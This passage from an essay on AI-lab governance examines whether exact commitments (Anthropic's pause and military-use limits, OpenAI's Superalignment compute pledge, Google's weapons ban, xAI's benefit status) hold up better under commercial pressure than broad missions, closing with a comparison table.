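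No list of promises covers everything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, so it gave the company no obvious basis for refusing to help with domestic surveillance. A long list of specific bans might even imply that the company considers everything else acceptable. A broad purpose covers demands that nobody foresaw. It also gives directors of a public benefit corporation legal justification for a costly refusal.

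These are good reasons not to fix technical thresholds for years ahead. They are weaker reasons against promises about procedure, because a duty to publish test results, or to get an outside evaluator's opinion before a release, doesn't become obsolete when models improve. The company can update the tests without changing the duty. It can also reduce the pressure to report a score of 79% by having someone outside the company choose and run the test.

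Anthropic's account also contains evidence that exact promises can work. The company says that its requirement for stronger protection against chemical and biological weapons led it to build better classifiers, which are systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It has kept these safeguards in force since May 2025 and has promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. This is the company's judgment of itself, but it was also explaining why other parts of the policy had failed, so it had no need to defend the whole policy. Anthropic described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, whereas keeping the promise it dropped might have stopped its business.

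The freedom that a broad mission gives directors helps a company resist commercial pressure only if the directors want to resist it. Eldar and Ørberg point out that "beneficial AI" is not a precise standard and that boards have considerable discretion over how commercial activity serves it. Directors can use that discretion to turn down a Pentagon contract or to sign it. A broad mission therefore restrains directors least when they are inclined to give in to commercial pressure. The best response to defenders of broad missions is probably to keep a broad purpose for unforeseen situations and add a few precise duties that the company can afford but can't easily remove.

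### Reverse causation and a small sample

If companies with clearer commitments drifted less, the clarity might not be the reason. Founders may write exact promises because they already intend to resist investors. A company may also be able to make exact promises only while it is under little pressure. Safe Superintelligence has no sales to protect, and Anthropic wrote its pause promise when it was much smaller.

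Commercial pressure can also make a company's commitments vaguer. Google and Anthropic removed specific promises as the market for their models grew. A researcher who surveyed companies afterward would find vague commitments at those under heavy pressure, and might wrongly conclude that vagueness had made them less able to resist it.

Comparing two promises at one company avoids some of these problems. In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause promise and held to its limits on military use. Its founders, mission and legal structure were the same for both decisions, so they can't explain the difference. Competition alone can't explain it either, because a rival could supply the Pentagon just as easily as it could overtake a company that had paused. The likely harm to Anthropic from keeping each promise differed much more. A long pause would have threatened its place among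 the leading developers, while the limits put at risk a contract and an uncertain share of its other sales. This suggests that the size of the sacrifice matters more than the wording, though one pair of decisions can't establish it.

There are too few companies for statistics to help much. Suppose companies had made ten commitments, five exact and five vague, and had kept three of the exact ones and one of the vague. If exactness made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the exact ones about 26% of the time. The comparison is even harder because people disagree about when a company has broken a vague commitment. Some exact commitments have been kept only because nothing has tested them, which may be true of OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI.

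The table sets out the main commitments. The grades for exactness are one reader's judgment.

| Commitment | How exact was it? | Who could change it? | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for Superalignment | Exact amount, no schedule | OpenAI's executives | Competing demand for processors | Team never got close to 20%, according to Kahn's sources, and closed in May 2024 |
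| xAI: benefit corporation status | Exact legal status, vague duties | Stockholders, with Musk in control | Unknown; xAI was raising money | Dropped in May 2024 |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Fairly exact | Google's executives | Defense demand and competition | Deleted in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Clear action, uncertain thresholds and an escape clause | Board, after consulting the trust | Competition from other developers | Dropped in February 2026; narrower promises to delay remain |
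| Anthropic: safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Fairly exact | Board, after consulting the trust | Cost and inconvenience to customers | In force since May 2025 |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Fairly exact | Anthropic's leaders | Government threats and lost sales | Kept; exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain still in dispute in November 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence: one product | Fairly exact | The company's leaders | Takeover interest and the need for funds | No other product by the end of 2025 |
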